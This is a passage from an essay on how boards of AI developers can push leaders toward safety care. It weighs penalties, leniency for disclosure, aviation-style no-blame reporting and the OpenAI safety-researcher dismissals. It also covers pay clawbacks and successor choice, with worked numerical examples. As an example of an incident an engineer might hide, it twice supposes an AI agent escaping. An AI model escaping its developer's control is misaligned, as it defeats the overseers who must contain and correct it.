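Leaders take more care under harsher boards, but those boards learn about fewer of the incidents that still happen. Leniency towards leaders who disclose incidents gives boards more information but slightly reduces care. Better detection of incidents improves both care and information, and makes harsher penalties safer to use. Inspectors, protected whistleblowers and outside evaluators therefore seem a better place to start than a stricter board.

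Research on financial news suggests that managers do behave like this. Baginski, Campbell and two colleagues studied the 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies in a standard share index. Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay* explains that managers who feared for their jobs delayed bad news, hoping something good would happen, and that younger managers delayed it more. The delay disappeared when the company had promised severance pay of about three to four times the manager's annual pay.

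Severance could also make disclosure the better choice for the leader in the example. If a leader who disclosed an incident and lost the post received 25 units, the expected loss from disclosing would fall from 30 to 0.3 × 75 = 22.5, below the 24 from hiding it. But *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* found that severance did not lead the quarter of managers with the most to lose from leaving, financially and otherwise, to disclose bad news sooner. The head of a leading AI developer surely belongs in that group.

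### Reporting without punishment

Aviation regulators gave up some punishment in return for information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding with air traffic control, but the warning hadn't reached TWA's pilots. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), then set up a national reporting system. NASA has run it since 1976, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

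NASA removes the names from the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by mistake and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. Denmark provides the clearest evidence that such protection produces more reports. After a 2001 law shielded air traffic controllers from punishment for mistakes they reported, they filed about 980 reports in a year, up from about 15 the year before. It is harder to show how many accidents the reports prevented, since aircraft and training were improving too.

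An AI version of aviation's reporting systems could let engineers report near misses to a neutral body that shares the lessons with every developer. Extending the protection to chief executives is more doubtful. Pilots sit in the aircraft and gain little by taking risks, whereas a chief executive may profit from speed while other people bear the harm. The aviation systems also protect pilots and controllers who make mistakes, not the airline's leaders.

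Staff reports matter in the disclosure example because they raise the chance of discovery. With the starting removal probabilities, a leader will disclose only if that chance is above 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The chance is already below 0.5, and it falls further if frightened staff stop talking to directors and outside evaluators.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 describe this danger. In their letter, quoted by Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they write that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They worry that their former colleagues no longer know what the company allows. One of them, Jasmine Wang, wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why", KJZZ reports.

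OpenAI rejects this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders say the company is extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* also quotes the company as saying that spirited and critical debates about safety happen there every day.

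The dismissals, even if justified, could have frightened staff. OpenAI says it generally keeps such matters private, and employees who don't know what the three did can't tell which conduct to avoid. A count of internal safety reports before and after the dismissals would be better evidence of a chilling effect than either side's statement.

### Who takes the blame

A leader can also keep their post after a known incident by blaming someone else. If this works half the time, the chance of removal after a known incident falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and in the first example the threshold for care falls from 4 to 2. Warren Boeker's *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992), a study of semiconductor companies, found that powerful chief executives tended to stay when results were poor, while the managers below them lost their posts.

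Wells Fargo, an American bank, dismissed about 5,300 employees over several years for opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, left only in October 2016, weeks after regulators had fined the bank and senators had questioned him in public. The board later investigated and put much of the blame on sales targets that senior managers had set and defended.

Putting pressure on leaders can make their employees less likely to report safety failures. An engineer who expects to take the blame for an AI agent's escape has a reason to keep quiet, and the chief executive may then sincerely tell the board that nothing has happened. A board can reduce this danger by asking who set the deadline and the testing budget, as well as who made the mistake.

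### What leaders have at stake

The examples assume that the post is worth 100 units, but its value varies a lot between leaders. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports a *Vanity Fair* interview in which Altman said that he holds no direct shares in OpenAI, only a tiny indirect interest through an old investment. He called this a mistake because it had made people trust him less. He also said he does the job because it is the most interesting and influential one in the world.

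If Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, dismissal would take away nearly everything he gets from the company, while a fall in its value, even one caused by an accident, would cost him almost nothing. Asked what would happen if OpenAI went public and missed its profit targets, he replied, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot, I don't know." He said that the mission would come first and that OpenAI was prepared to grow more slowly than it could. He has also said that OpenAI must be willing to pause or withhold its most powerful models, and that developers should be more open about serious accidents, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). These promises are easy to make before a listing, though his lack of shares makes them more credible.

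Dario Amodei's shares in Anthropic were worth about $20 billion in late November 2026, before deducting the gifts he has promised, and he wouldn't ordinarily lose them if he lost his post. The shares give him reasons both to avoid accidents and to release products early, so their overall effect on safety could be good or bad.

A board can instead tie pay to safety. In the first example, a bonus of 5 units that the leader would lose after any known incident would raise the threshold for care by only 0.4. The bonus would have to be 50 units to match the threat of removal. Microsoft made security a factor in its senior executives' pay in 2024, after hackers read American officials' email through its systems. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus and received $5.2 million, about half what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose to about $79 million,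 most of it in shares.

Taking back past pay can cost a leader more than removal does. Wells Fargo recovered or cancelled about $69 million of Stumpf's pay. Since 2023, American stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on accounts later found to be wrong, even if the executive wasn't at fault. An AI agent's escape wouldn't make a company's accounts wrong, so an AI developer would need its own rule. It could hold back part of each year's pay for, say, five years and cancel it if investigators found that the leader had ignored or hidden a danger. This would also work on a leader whom the board can't do without, though a leader who takes little pay would have little to lose.

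Losing the post may damage a leader's reputation less than expected. Kyle Vogt founded a household robot company and raised $150 million within about six months of resigning from Cruise. If leaders expect investors to back them again within months, their loss from removal is less than 100 units.

### Who would take over

Dismissing a careless leader makes a developer safer only if the successor is more careful. In the learning model, some leaders are more careful than others, so a new appointment may help. In the model of speed and care, how careful a leader is depends on their situation. If speed is worth 6 units to whoever runs the company and the expected loss is 4, the successor will choose speed too.

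Research on ordinary companies offers only limited guidance. Connelly and colleagues cite two 1995 studies that found large improvements in performance after a forced departure, but a later review of many studies found a short-term decline after a change of chief executive. New leaders who arrive after a dismissal are more likely to change the company's strategy. None of this research concerns safety, although a leader who is willing to abandon a predecessor's projects could find it easier to cancel a dangerous one.

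A successor from inside the company knows its systems but has probably helped to approve the releases that caused the trouble, while an outsider is freer to change course but may not have the staff's confidence. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, who had said publicly two months earlier that he favoured slowing AI development down considerably. He lasted only days. The staff who revolted were defending Altman more than rejecting Shear's opinions, but the episode shows how little time a cautious successor may get.

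A successor may also take over a company that has just paused its work and lost ground to rivals. Participants in the race experiment were most inclined to take risks in that position. Directors who want a careful successor would have to say in advance how much delay they will accept, and judge the new leader by that standard when rivals release their next models.

A dismissed leader might start a rival developer and take researchers along. In Gan's model, each additional developer makes the others race harder, and total risk rises in the cases he calculates. A non-compete clause could delay the new company, but California, where most of the leading developers are based, doesn't generally enforce such clauses.
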